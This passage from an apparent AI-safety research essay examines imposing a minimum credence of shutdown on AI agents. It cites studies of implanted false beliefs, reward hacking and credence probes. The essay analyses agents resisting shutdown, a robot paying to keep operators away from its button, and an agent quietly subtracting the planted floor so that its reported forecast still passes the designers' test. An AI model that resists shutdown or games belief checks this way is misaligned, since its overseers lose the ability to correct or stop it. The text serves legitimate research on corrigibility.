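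*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to measure credences in small Llama models before and after this kind of training. Credences that started near 0 tended to rise the most, and those that started near 1 tended to fall the most. Some of this is expected, since a credence near 0 has little room to fall. Still, training can evidently raise a very low credence, whereas conditionalization would not raise a credence of 0. The training also had side effects. After an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on documents asserting that the results of calculations depend on location, its average credence in a set of obvious truths fell from 0.90 to 0.70.

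Developers would find it convenient to set such beliefs without retraining the model each time. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to treat anything inside a special prompt tag as known fact. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag as its source. For facts the model hadn't seen in training, the rate of such responses was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

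When challenged, the model abandoned the implanted beliefs more easily than beliefs from ordinary document training. The implanted beliefs were also weaker when they concerned events after the model's original training data ended, because the model tended to attribute those facts to its prompt. A notice about tonight's shutdown would concern such an event.

A model may also pass tests of belief without the belief guiding its later learning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as acceptable. They hoped this would keep the model from concluding that it was badly behaved in general if it later learned to hack. The model seemed to believe the documents when tested, but after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared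 with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents.

Documents that created a new association between hacking and certain ethical views did steer later learning as intended, but Jose and Stastny conclude that the method is unreliable at overriding associations a model already has. An implanted belief that shutdown is possible might therefore pass every test and still not affect what the model learns from a long series of tasks in which nobody shuts it down.

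### Reading a language model's credences

To enforce a floor on the probability of shutdown, designers also need to check that it holds, and the easiest way is to ask the agent how likely shutdown is. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's answer to a single question about an event's probability with an estimate of its belief based on many of its responses. The single answer gave over 90% of the full estimate's predictive power for the best models, but was a much poorer guide for weak ones.

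A model's stated probability may also leave out information that affects its actions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests for this by predicting the true state of affairs first from the stated probability alone, then from the stated probability and the model's action together. If adding the action improves the prediction, the model acted on information missing from its stated probability. Such a test would be worth trying on a model that gives shutdown a probability of 0.01 when asked but never prepares for it.

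Researchers can also use a model's choices to check directly whether its probability of shutdown is above zero. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) first asks a model for a probability five times, without showing it any payoffs, and averages the answers. It then offers the model decisions in which one option is better if the probability is above a chosen threshold and another is better if it is below. In one version, the model can pay 100 for insurance that pays out 100 divided by the threshold if the event happens. To test for a probability of shutdown above 0.001, researchers could offer insurance that costs 100 and pays out 100,000 if the model is shut down.

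Small probabilities are still the hardest to read. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether each of seven recent models had consistent probabilities. For example, a model's probability that a claim is true should equal the average of its probabilities for the claim given a careful source and given a careless one, weighted by how likely the source is to be each. GPT-6.1 Sol came closest, with an average gap of 0.08 on the log-odds scale, while Claude Haiku 5.5 had a gap of 0.37. A gap of 0.37 would be the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and about 0.014.

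That would be tolerable for checking a floor, but the test gives no evidence about credences that small, because Potash used questions whose correct answers lay between 0.1 and 0.9 and treated any answer below 0.01 as 0.01. Probes can't detect exact zeros either, because the formula that turns their readings into probabilities never gives exactly 0.

If designers retrain a model whenever its measured belief in shutdown falls too low, they may also make the measurement less reliable. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded their model for acting on the tagged facts without naming the tag, and its measured belief rose. But the reward closely resembled their main measure of belief, so they found that measure harder to trust afterwards. A model trained in this way to report a credence of at least 0.01 might learn to report that number without believing it. For now, designers can enforce an exact floor only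 in a program that has an explicit forecast. In a language model, they can make a belief in possible shutdowns more likely and look for signs of it.

### Which agents a floor makes safer

Suppose designers do manage to impose a floor of 0.01. For the ordinary maximizer that loses 1,000 units if it is shut down and 1 if it resists, this is ten times the threshold at which it resists. The result depends on what the floor applies to:

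| What the agent believes | Expected loss from doing nothing | Expected loss from resisting |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will press the button | 0 | 1 |
| A press has a 0.01 chance, and resisting would defeat it | 10 | 1 |
| Shutdown has a 0.01 chance whatever the agent does | 10 | 11 |

Setting a minimum probability that the button will be pressed puts the agent in the second row of the table, so it resists shutdown. Actually pressing the button at random has the same effect if the agent can disable it. A minimum below 0.001 would avoid this resistance at the stakes assumed here, but not if the agent had ten or a hundred times as much to lose.

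The mixing formula gives the third row if designers mix the same *q* into the forecast for every act. The agent then treats the extra 0.01 as beyond its influence, so the floor gives it no new reason to resist. This can fail because the added belief may not match how shutdown works. If the agent reasons that any shutdown would come through a button it can disable, the second row applies again. Operators could make the third row accurate by placing a timer that cuts the power at random somewhere the agent can't reach. All of this does little to weaken any motive the agent already has to resist, because the mixing reduces the difference that resisting makes by only 1%.

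Keeping the probability of a button press above zero gives an agent that values a safe stop a reason to maintain its button. The factory robot would give up nothing to maintain its button if its credence in a press were 0, but up to about 0.08 units if it were 0.01. However, the robot gets only 8 units if someone presses the button and it stops properly, compared with 10 if nobody presses it. At a credence of 0.01, it would therefore also give up as much as 0.02 units to keep its operators away from the button. Designers can weaken that motive by making a proper stop worth nearly as much to the robot as an uninterrupted run.

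Neutral agents benefit most from a probability floor. If designers mix the same distribution *q* into every act's forecast, and *q* covers every trajectory-length, then all the agent's options give positive probability to the same trajectory-lengths. Neutrality therefore applies, and the agent won't use up resources to change when it is shut down. A floor of one in a trillion works as well as one of 0.01, as long as the computer doesn't round it to zero.

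But *q* then has to specify what would happen in a life of each length, as well as how likely that length is. If the agent's own forecast gives a length zero probability, its expectations for that length come entirely from *q*, and Neutrality+ gives them full weight. The paperclip agent that was certain of a short life if it allowed shutdown would still resist if, under *q*, it would make no paperclips in a longer one. The repair based on Popper functions had the same problem. The advantage of a floor is that it makes the probabilities positive, so Thornley's proofs still apply.

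### What a floor costs

A floor makes the agent's forecasts wrong whenever the true chance of shutdown is lower. Suppose the true chance is close to zero, but the agent has a floor of 0.01 for each day. It will value a contract that pays $100 if it is shut down that day at $1 or more, so it will pay 90 cents for one every morning and lose about $328 a year. The floor also distorts the agent's plans. If the agent applies the floor to each day separately, it assigns a probability of only 0.026 to surviving a year, so an ordinary maximizer will turn down worthwhile projects that take a few months. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ mostly avoids this second problem because it ignores how probable each trajectory length is.

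A floor can also let a very unlikely outcome with large stakes dominate the agent's decisions. Suppose the floor keeps the agent's credence that it will never be shut down at one in a million, and the agent values an endless life at a billion units. That possibility adds 1,000 units to an act's expected utility, enough to outweigh everything the agent could achieve in an ordinary run. If an endless life had infinite value, every act that left it possible would have infinite expected utility, and the agent couldn't rank those acts. Limiting the utility of any one life prevents the infinities, but the limit also has to be small compared with 1 divided by the floor to keep the floor from dominating ordinary decisions.

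Finally, the agent may discover the floor and correct for it. If it knows *ε* and *q*, it can recover its original forecast with simple algebra:

*p* = (*p*′ − *εq*) / (1 − *ε*).

An agent that knows *ε* and *q* can subtract their contribution and recover its own forecast. If its mixed credence in a shutdown is 0.01, and *ε* and *q* contribute exactly 0.01 of that, its own forecast was 0. Training may encourage this correction even if the agent never examines its code. If the agent gets more reward by ignoring the floor, the part of it that makes decisions can learn to subtract the added amount, while its reported forecast still passes the designers' test. Like any other false belief that designers plant, the floor stops working once the agent recognizes it as false.

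If designers really do shut the agent down at random, the probability of shutdown is actually above zero, so the agent has no error to correct. Designers can also set a floor, or minimum probability, based on how often the agent's model is wrong. If events the agent rated as practically impossible have happened twice in 10,000 cases, a floor of about 0.0002 is a reasonable estimate of how often such ratings are wrong. An agent that understood where this number came from would have no reason to remove it. However, the agent's record of ordinary mistakes may be a poor guide to how often it is wrong about shutdown.
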